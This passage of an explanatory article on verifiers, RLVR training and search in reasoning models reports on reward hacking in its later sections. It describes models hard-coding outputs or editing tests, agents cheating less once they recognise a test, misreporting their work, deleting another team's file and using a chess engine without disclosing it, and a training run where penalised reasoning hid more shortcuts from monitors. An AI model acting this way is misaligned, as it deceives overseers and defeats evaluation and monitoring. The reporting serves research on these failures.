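| 1.5 billion, solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion, checking | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
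| 3 billion, solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3 billion, checking | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion, solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion, checking | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and gave shorter answers. One possible explanation is that judging a solution often means working through the problem again. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to fewer redundant rechecks. Combining the two kinds of training worked better than training only on solving.

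The paper also argues that learning to solve problems doesn't improve checking. The results for the two smaller models fit this claim, but the largest model's judging accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8% when it was trained on solving, nearly as much as when it was trained on checking. Every verdict was graded against an answer key, so the models didn't learn to check on their own.

### Training on problems a model writes

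Unlike an answer key, a formal checker can grade solutions to problems that no one has solved yet, so a model can write its own exercises. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tried this with the programming language Rust in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. Each exercise was a formal specification, which states the permitted inputs and the conditions the output must satisfy. A solution had to include a program and enough proof for a checker called Verus to confirm that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

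In each round, the solver made ten attempts at each exercise. The software labelled exercises easy if at least 80% of attempts passed, medium if 20% to 80% did, hard if some but fewer than 20% did, and impossible if none did. A second model saw twelve labelled examples and wrote new exercises at a requested difficulty. The software then fine-tuned the solver on at most one verified solution per exercise, starting each time from the original model.

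A 3-billion-parameter model trained in this way solved 25.3% of one set of unfamiliar problems with a single attempt at each. Expert iteration on the original exercises alone gave 11.0%. When the researchers removed the check and trained on every solution, right or wrong, the result fell to 11.3%, so the extra exercises helped little without verification.

Repeating the loop also helped. On the original exercises, the solver scored 21.0% when 1,000 new exercises were added in one batch and 42.3% when the same number were added over five rounds. Later exercises could be adapted to what the solver had learned, but control over difficulty was loose, with solvers passing 55% of the time on exercises meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

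Wilf and colleagues chose expert iteration over GRPO because Verus, the checker, sometimes fails to confirm a correct program, though it never accepts one that violates its specification. GRPO would make such a correct program less likely, while expert iteration would only leave it out of the training data. Verification with Verus also doesn't show whether an exercise is worth solving. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that only requires a sorted output.

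### Why the curves cross

All these methods can raise the success rate of a single attempt. It is harder to establish whether RLVR also lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models at up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the starting models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems with 128 samples than its trained version did. The same pattern appeared in programming and in math problems with pictures.

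For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average accuracy has risen from 16% to 45%, but its average coverage with 256 samples has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes solutions the base model can already produce easier to sample, but doesn't create new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found them about as likely as the answers it tended to write itself, though they tested this on only two problems.

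Less random output was only part of the reason for the narrowing. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's raised its coverage a little, but the base model's coverage was still higher. Fine-tuning on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, raised coverage well above the base model's. This is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' proof, because the proof assumes an expert close to the base model.

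### Right answers from bad reasoning

Coverage counts any right answer, however the model reached it. This is a serious weakness on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 23% chance of finding the answer in 256 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. If the base model's right answers are lucky more often than the RLVR model's, the crossing curves overstate what the base model can do. Cai and colleagues cite two studies in which RLVR looks better when the measure takes the reasoning into account.

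Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, excluding one ambiguous case, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model was luckier. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

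Single-attempt scores can understate a base model's ability because the checker may miss a correct answer presented in an unexpected form. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was correct, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Some of the apparent gain from RLVR therefore comes from learning to present answers the way the checker expects.

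### Gains that the average conceals

A model can gain the ability to solve some problems even as its average coverage falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed individual problems during training and found that some became solvable after the base model had failed all 256 attempts. A larger number changed from solvable to unsolved, so the average still fell. The base model may have been able to solve some of the problems it failed, because a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

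One explanation for the loss of coverage is that training continues for too long. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of success is 1/8, and its coverage with 256 samples (the chance that at least one is correct) is 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise its coverage, but it can still make the model repeat the solutions it already produces most often. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

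The researchers then trained only on problems that the model had just failed all eight times. The model would learn nothing from these under GRPO, because subtracting the group's average reward leaves zero when every answer is wrong. Their method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the average, so training makes the sampled mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including any correct solutions. Coverage rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

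A refined version of this method matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all four benchmarks. Its largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, was 3 of 30 problems, and the other gains were at most 0.4 points. The experiments used one training set and a 7-billion-parameter model, so they give a reason to doubt Yue and colleagues' conclusion but don't establish that RLVR generally adds much.

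Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making familiar steps more reliable can open up long solutions that were practically unreachable. Suppose a solution needs 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete all 30 about once in 44,000 attempts, so coverage with 256 samples is 0.6%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90% without teaching the model any new kind of step, about 4% of attempts succeed and coverage is almost 100%.

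### Finding a first success

Solved examples can help train a model that never succeeds on its own. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) placed two solved examples before half the training problems, then gradually phased the examples out. They tested this on Q, a terse programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code. The model solved none of the test problems before training, 5.0% after ordinary GRPO, and 26.3% after GRPO with the temporary examples. Ordinary GRPO had mostly taught the model to write valid Q, since 89.1% of its programs were valid but few did what the problem asked.

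Cai and colleagues trained a model in three rounds with help from a stronger one. At the start of each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem from the weaker model to find problems near the limit of its ability. The stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, half of which the weaker model had never solved. The researchers fine-tuned the weaker model on these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on a selected range of problems.

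Across five models, this raised average coverage with 256 samples by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The new models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved, so the total number of unsolved problems fell by only 188. The gains can't be credited to verification alone, since the stronger model's solutions included ideas that the weaker model may not have had.

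In the same experiments, Qwen3-8B was an exception to Yue and colleagues' pattern. Ordinary RLVR raised its coverage on all three benchmarks, from 12.2% to 36.7% on one, and did better than the curriculum on two. But some starting scores look too low. A reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2% of one benchmark's problems in a single attempt, while an older model without reasoning training solved 49.8%. If a length limit cut off the reasoning model's answers, for example, some of the later gains may reflect learning to finish within the limit.

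Longer training might also help. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study in which prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. Careful control probably matters as much as length, because coverage fell as training continued in experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen, Zheng and colleagues.

### Sharpening what a model already favours

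Researchers often say that RLVR merely "sharpens" a model, but the word has two meanings. In one account of self-improvement, which Setlur and colleagues mention, sharpening makes a model more confident in its most likely solution, on the assumption that this solution is correct. This approach judges solutions by the model's own probabilities instead of an outside verifier.

The problem about Jeff and Brad shows how sharpening differs from RLVR. Suppose the model answers 100 in 50% of samples, 80 in 37.5% and 400 in 12.5%. Sharpening by squaring these probabilities and rescaling them gives 61.5% for 100, 34.6% for 80 and 3.8% for 400, so the wrong answer 100 becomes more likely. RLVR would instead make the correct answer, 80, more likely, because the answer key supplies information that the model's own probabilities don't contain. When the most common answer is already right, both methods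 make it more likely.

People who describe RLVR as sharpening usually mean that it shifts probability towards correct solutions the model could already produce. Some studies of the network's weights support this reading. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) split the change in each weight matrix into simple patterns and kept only the strongest, rescaled to the size of the full change. When they did this every ten steps while training on Countdown problems, test accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. They take this as a sign that RLVR mainly improves sampling. But a simple change to the weights could also add an ability, so the finding doesn't settle the question.

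Studies of activations disagree as well. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes what a model writes but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 features, or recognisable patterns of activation, whose measured link to reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper interprets these as new reasoning behaviours, but they may have been present earlier and too weak to detect.

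### Search whose results stay in the weights

RLVR fits the definition of search because the verifier's judgements of one group of answers affect what the model tries next. The search produces a changed network, rather than an answer as in a best-of-N system. This resembles Newell and Simon's idea of building part of the test into the generator.

RLVR has trouble when no candidate succeeds, as a search would. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every candidate fails, and a few solved examples can make a large difference. Search can also settle too early on one approach, which is why AlphaEvolve keeps separate populations of programs. RLVR appears to have the same problem. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) finds that training compresses a model's reasoning into a small number of recurring structures, and the loss of coverage is also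 consistent with settling too early.

Training also stores only part of what the search finds. Yue and colleagues compared the trained model's accuracy on one attempt with the base model's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The base model's coverage was more than 40 points higher with every training method they tried. Some of that coverage may come from lucky guesses, but a base model with many samples and a perfect verifier would still have beaten the trained model's single attempt by a wide margin.

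The search interpretation still allows a model to go beyond its starting point. Each update changes which candidates the model is likely to produce, so a solution that was nearly impossible to sample at first may turn up later. The newly solved problems that Chen, Zheng and colleagues report and the example of the 30-step solution are both consistent with this.

Other results are harder to describe as stored search. RLVR finds solutions to training problems whose answers are usually already known, but it is useful because it improves performance on different problems. A list of successful solutions would not do that, so the network must also generalise from them. The description fits Chen, Wang and colleagues' results even less well, because their training rewarded models only for verdicts on answers and never selected one solution over another. The models still learned to solve problems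 about as well as models trained to solve them.

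## What happens when the verifier is wrong?

A verifier that rejects a correct answer mostly wastes time, as long as the system can sample another correct one. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm, because a search system returns it and a model in training learns from it.

### Sampling until something passes

Suppose a system samples answers to a problem until the verifier accepts one, then returns that answer. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right, known as precision, is therefore

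**precision = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f).**

The precision of a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones depends on how often the model is right. If the model is right 10% of the time, precision is 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.045), or 68%. If the model is right 1% of the time, precision falls to 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%, because there are 99 wrong answers for every right one and the verifier accepts about five of them.

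Drawing more samples raises the chance that one passes the verifier, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of success with N samples as precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s is the chance that a single sample passes. If a single sample is correct with probability p = 0.1, the system succeeds 53% of the time with 10 samples and 68% with 100. Coverage with 100 samples is above 99.9%, which leaves a generation-verification gap of 32 points that further sampling cannot close. A stricter verifier could close it, but to reach 90% precision at p = 0.01, it would have to accept no more than about one in 940 wrong answers.

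The formula assumes that samples are independent and that p, t and f stay the same across samples. These assumptions hold when a fixed model answers one problem repeatedly without seeing its earlier attempts. Like the coverage formula, it doesn't work for an average over problems of different difficulty. For example, a model checked by the same verifier might be right 50% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the rest.

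| Most samples allowed per problem | Problems with a right answer returned | Problems with a wrong answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 4% |
| 4 | 46% | 11% |
| 10 | 51% | 22% |
| No limit | 56% | 44% |

The first few samples settle most of the easy problems. After that, nearly all the answers the verifier accepts are for hard problems, where 84% of accepted answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is four samples, even if sampling takes no compute.

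### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. Their verifier was the small set of tests that comes with each problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. They then checked which accepted programs were correct by running a much larger set of tests called HumanEval+.

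The wrong programs that passed had fairly ordinary bugs. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted every number to a whole number. The original tests didn't catch this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed when its input was an empty list.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the verifier. For some, the share was so large that even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues also applied a penalty for each wrong program returned. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

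The best limit varied a lot between models when the penalty was low. The researchers couldn't explain why errors built up quickly for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models. Much of the effect came from a minority of problems with poor tests. These models are old, and newer ones would solve most of HumanEval at the first attempt. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it also applies to newer models on problems that they rarely solve and that have incomplete tests.

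### The highest score out of many

Because best-of-N returns only the top-scoring candidate, one rare verifier error can decide the result. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right and score 0.9, one in 1,000 is wrong but scores 0.99, and the rest are wrong and score 0.3. Best-of-N succeeds if the pool contains a right answer and no wrong answer that scores 0.99. The chance of this is 10% with one sample, 95% with 50 and 14% with 2,000. The drop at large sample sizes is called over-optimisation, and it is consistent with the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates.

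Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, produced the effect on tasks where they could check every answer. Each task had a hidden program made of four operations, chosen from six such as "add 1", "double" and "square". A candidate program's true score was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. They also trained a crude scorer that counted the operations and pairs of operations in a program without running it.

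The average true score with one sample was 0.079 for either verifier. With 2,048 samples, choosing by running the programs raised it to 0.831. Choosing by the crude scorer raised it until about 512 samples, after which it fell to 0.104. The scorer's ratings of the chosen programs kept rising, so anyone who looked only at those ratings would have thought the search was still improving.

An imperfect verifier doesn't always cause a decline. Reddy and Karmakar prove that if true quality and the verifier's score both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ between them, best-of-N gets exactly ρ times the improvement a perfect verifier would give. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the improvement at every N but never turns it into a loss. A loss occurs only if the verifier is especially unreliable among the candidates it scores highest. When the researchers repeated the experiment with about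 ten billion possible programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling.

Whether to take the top-scoring answer or any acceptable one is therefore an empirical question. Iyengar compared the two using published data from Weaver, which combines weak verifiers. On competition math, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers a language-model judge accepted. On hard science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to a judge.

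### Better models make better mistakes

A verifier's rates t and f vary. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models attempt about 4,400 problems in math, general knowledge and logic, then had every model judge the others' solutions. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

Judges accepted a smaller share of right answers (t) on hard problems, while their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. The transcripts suggest this is because a judge often works out its own answer and compares, so on a hard problem it may reject a right answer that disagrees with its own wrong one. On the hard problems, 39.1% of mistaken rejections contained an error of this kind.

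The generator mainly affected f, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Weak models often contradict themselves or make mistakes in simple steps. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which leaves few visible errors for the verifier to catch. If half the answers are right and the verifier accepts 95% of those, the rise in f lowers precision from 75% to 53%, compared with 50% with no verifier.

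A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard math problems, judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Filtering answers with a judge also narrowed the differences between generators. On one group of fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B fell from 10.3 points to 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

Test suites have a similar problem. Iyengar finds that HumanEval's original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although they found that false positives were more common with weaker models. The two results are compatible because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that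 are wrong.

Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests accept every right program. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though its mistakes are harder to catch.

### More answers or more checks?

A fixed budget can be spent on more answers, a better model or more checks of each answer. Iyengar tested several rules of thumb for dividing it, using published samples from math, science and programming benchmarks, and each rule did badly in at least one case.

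A smaller model can be a better choice than the strongest one when the compute budget is small. In one comparison, a sample from Llama-3-70B took about eight times as much compute as one from Llama-3-8B. A budget of four Llama-3-8B samples was therefore too small for even one Llama-3-70B sample, but it was enough for the smaller model to solve 36% of the math problems.

How much repeated checking helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On the science questions, nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. On competition math they made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight available judges. A majority vote makes an answer more likely to be accepted if most judges would accept it,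 whether or not it is right. Voting raises precision only if it increases the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. On the math problems, it multiplied the acceptance rate by 1.026 for right answers and 1.052 for wrong ones.

Checking can hurt when there is only one candidate. Iyengar studied patches for real software, using a language model's confidence as the check. With one patch per bug, always submitting it fixed 32.5% of bugs, while submitting it only when confidence was above 0.5 fixed 25.1%, because the filter rejected good patches and there were no others to submit. The best policy was to use no filter with one patch, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

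Iyengar instead proposes running a small pilot on problems with known answers to estimate p, t, f and how often errors coincide, then using those estimates to calculate the best split. On new problems, this came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one. On programming contests with real tests, however, using the strongest model did about as well. The method also requires labelled problems that resemble the new ones, and a new pilot whenever the generator changes.

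### Random mistakes in training

Random verifier mistakes seem to be less dangerous in training than in search, even though the model learns from every verdict. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed GRPO, the common form of RLVR, with a verifier that sometimes gives the wrong verdict. In its mathematical model, the result depends on whether the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate (t) than wrong ones (f). If t is higher, training makes right answers more common. If the rates are equal, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if f is higher, the model gets worse.

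A poor verifier might accept right answers with probability t = 0.6 and wrong ones with probability f = 0.4. If the model is right 10% of the time, only 14% of the answers this verifier accepts are right, so it is almost useless as a filter. It still works as a reward because training averages over a great many verdicts, even though single verdicts are often misleading. The average reward is 0.42 and its standard deviation is 0.49, so a right answer has an average advantage of (0.6 − 0.42) ÷ 0.49, or about +0.37, and a wrong one about −0.04.

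Rad and colleagues argue that random noise in the rewards slows learning, but that with enough training the model should end up as accurate as one trained with clean rewards. False negatives slow the last stage of training more than false positives do. In that stage, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to 1/time² if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only in proportion to 1/time if it sometimes does.

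The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupting the rewards. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when t − f was positive and fell when it was negative. The runs made only two passes through the data, so they are stronger evidence for the direction of learning than for the claim that noisy training eventually catches up.

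This makes Stroebl and colleagues' concern about training data less serious for RLVR than for expert iteration. They suggested that imperfect tests would hold back reasoning models by letting wrong solutions into the training set. The precision formula applies directly to expert iteration. With the verifier in the first example and p = 0.01, 84% of the solutions in the training set would be wrong. RLVR also learns from rejected answers, which cancels much of the noise if the verifier's mistakes are random.

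### Learning to pass the tests

A test suite usually accepts the same kinds of wrong program every time, so a model can learn to write them, which researchers call reward hacking. The model might hard-code the expected outputs, edit the tests, or make the program exit with a success code before any test has run.

If one program in a group of eight solves the problem and another passes by hard-coding the outputs, GRPO gives both the same advantage. On a problem the model can't yet solve, the hard-coded program may be the only one that passes, and GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on the hardest problems. Rad and colleagues' condition doesn't rule this out, because t − f can be positive overall even if the verifier accepts one kind of wrong answer every time.

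Reddy and Karmakar ran a controlled comparison using GRPO with a trained scorer in place of tests. They trained one model against a scorer that never changed. The model's scores rose, but its true reward, measured by running its programs, fell by 90%. For a second model, they ran 10% of the outputs during training and used the results to keep updating the scorer, and the final true reward was six times the first model's. In a third version, the scorer got the same number of new labels from a language-model judge, and the result was worse than with labels from execution.

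Even the second model probably got worse, because if both figures refer to the same starting level, six times a tenth of that level is only 60% of it.

A model that has learned to exploit one flawed test might just have a bad habit, or it might now aim to satisfy whatever grades it. To tell these apart, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of RLVR and used invented documents to teach each one what its grader likes and what another authority, such as its users, likes. They then measured whose preferences each version followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) replicated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the original study's shift towards the grader. RLVR therefore doesn't seem to produce this shift in every model, although Olmo 3's training may have offered less to exploit.

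### How often do current models cheat?

The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that launched a public tracker in December 2026. The reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The table combines Faisal's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

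| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition is broad enough to include harmful actions other than faking a test result. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

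Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30% on a benchmark still in development at Goodhart Labs. The two models scored the same on Gray Swan's test.

A further experiment in the same post gives a reason to distrust low cheating rates. The researcher took one scenario in which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look more honest on benchmarks than it is in ordinary use. The work took a couple of days and covered a single scenario, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

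Cheating was also easy to miss. The automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, and peralice at first took these for grader errors because the model's explanations sounded reasonable. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers the model claimed to use differed from the ones in its code. In another task, which asked for a faster program, the model moved an unusual amount of the work outside the part the test timed.

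Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess against a strong program in a test of "your ability". In all 20 games, Astra used a chess engine that was available on the computer and didn't disclose this in its final report. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself. Under that definition, Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, but the result suggests that the model could follow the rule once it was explicit. Unclear wording is a weaker explanation for Astra's failure to report that it had used the engine.

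### Penalising what the model writes

Developers often discover cheating by reading a model's chain of thought, because a model may write that it is going to hard-code an answer before doing so. Developers may be tempted to penalise such statements in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage.

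Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, even though silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

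Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, because ordinary reinforcement learning against a flawed check might also produce one.

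The chain of thought had served as a second verifier, revealing cheating that the main check missed. Once training rewarded the model for satisfying this second verifier, the model could game it as easily as the main check.

### Reducing the damage

Better tests are the most direct remedy because they lower f. They have to be much better where right answers are rare, as the figure of one wrong answer in 940 shows. Tests also become less reliable as models change, because a new model may make mistakes that earlier models didn't make and the old tests don't catch.

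A trained scorer's pass mark can be adjusted when the generator changes, an option that a suite of pass-or-fail tests doesn't offer. Iyengar compared how 19 scorers rated wrong answers from a weaker and a stronger Llama model. With the same pass mark for both models, 16 of the 19 passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would produce. The scorers had been giving the stronger model higher marks for right and wrong answers alike.

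A scorer can also learn from its own mistakes. In Reddy and Karmakar's smaller experiments, executing the programs that the scorer ranked highest improved it about ten times as much per label as executing random ones. This makes sense because best-of-N exploits errors at the top of the ranking. However, their method for detecting when scores had drifted too far from the programs' actual results failed its first test, so developers would still need another way to know when to intervene.

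When a reliable check is too expensive to use every time, a system can save it for doubtful cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) studies a cheap verifier that scores each answer, backed up by an expensive one such as a human expert. If the score is an accurate probability that the answer is right, the best policy has two thresholds. It accepts answers above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the expensive verifier.

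The thresholds depend on how bad each mistake is. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as making ten expert checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as making four. If w is the verifier's probability that the answer is right, accepting is better than checking when 10 × (1 − w) is less than 1, so the upper threshold is 0.9. Rejecting is better than checking when 4w is less than 1, so the lower threshold is 0.25. A verifier that scores most answers near 0 or 1 saves many expert checks, while one that scores everything near 0.5 saves none, even if its probabilities are accurate.

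Scores are seldom accurate probabilities, and they can drift as the model and the questions change. Kiyani and colleagues therefore adjust the thresholds during use. Their algorithm also sends a small random share of the clear cases to the expert, and becomes stricter when these reveal too many mistakes. They prove that both kinds of error stay close to limits the user has chosen, whatever the questions are and however bad the cheap verifier is. If the cheap verifier were useless, the algorithm would keep errors near those limits by sending almost everything to the expert. In tests on math problems and step-by-step puzzles, it was about as reliable as having the expert check every answer and needed far fewer expert checks. The guarantee covers only disagreements with the expert, so it doesn't protect against wrong answers that both verifiers accept.

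## Do reasoning models run a separate search program when they answer?

Most of the systems described so far have published designs, so anyone can see which part proposes answers and which part verifies them. Companies that sell reasoning models publish much less. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users, but it said that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

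More thinking could mean that the model writes one longer chain of thought. It could also mean that a separate program has the model write many chains, or branch off from unfinished ones, and uses a verifier to choose between them.

### The case for a search program

In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* (Interconnects, 2024), AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that o1 "is doing an online search for the user", meaning that it searches while it answers, not that it searches the web. He guessed that o1 writes several candidates for each reasoning step and rates them, using one network as both the generator and the process reward model.

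Lambert based part of his argument on price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, although he thought the network was no larger than GPT-4o, so he suspected that users were paying for candidates they never saw. OpenAI had also published a chart of accuracy against the computation used per answer, which suggested that its engineers could control that computation with a setting such as the number of branches. But prices don't have to follow costs, and an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert reported that remark but doubted that it was a complete description.

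François Chollet made a similar claim about o3 that December. He created ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and o3 scored up to 87.5%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet cautioned that "we can only speculate", then described o3 as searching over possible chains of thought, perhaps somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches over moves in a board game. He wrote that the search was "presumably guided by some kind of evaluator model".

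Chollet argued that an ordinary language model retrieves a memorised procedure and applies it, which fails when every puzzle has a new rule. A system that solves such puzzles must, in his view, combine familiar pieces into a new program, and he regarded a chain of thought as a program written in English. Search would explain how o3 found the right program and why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. Others quickly took up the idea, including the programmer Simon Willison, who wondered whether o3 "even qualifies as an LLM any more".

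### Four candidate mechanisms

Shortly before o3 appeared, Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, had set out four ways in which OpenAI might have built o1.

| Candidate | How it would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on the ones that reach right answers | Simple, with good results in earlier work | No evidence that it teaches a model to plan or correct itself |
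| Process rewards | Use step scores to steer the sampling, then train on the successful chains | Guidance during reasoning is effective | The model and its guide have to merge into one chain of thought |
| Tree search, as in AlphaZero | Search over steps with a guide, check the outcomes, train both the model and the guide, and repeat | A famous success in games | Expensive and complex, and OpenAI's comments pointed away from it |
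| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, search for a correction, and train on the whole text, including the mistake | A single model learns to correct itself | Complex training and little evidence |

All four are mainly training methods. Rush and Ritter assumed that the finished o1 was a single language model writing one coherent chain. If so, even the tree search would have run only during training, and "o1 uses search" could be true only in that sense.

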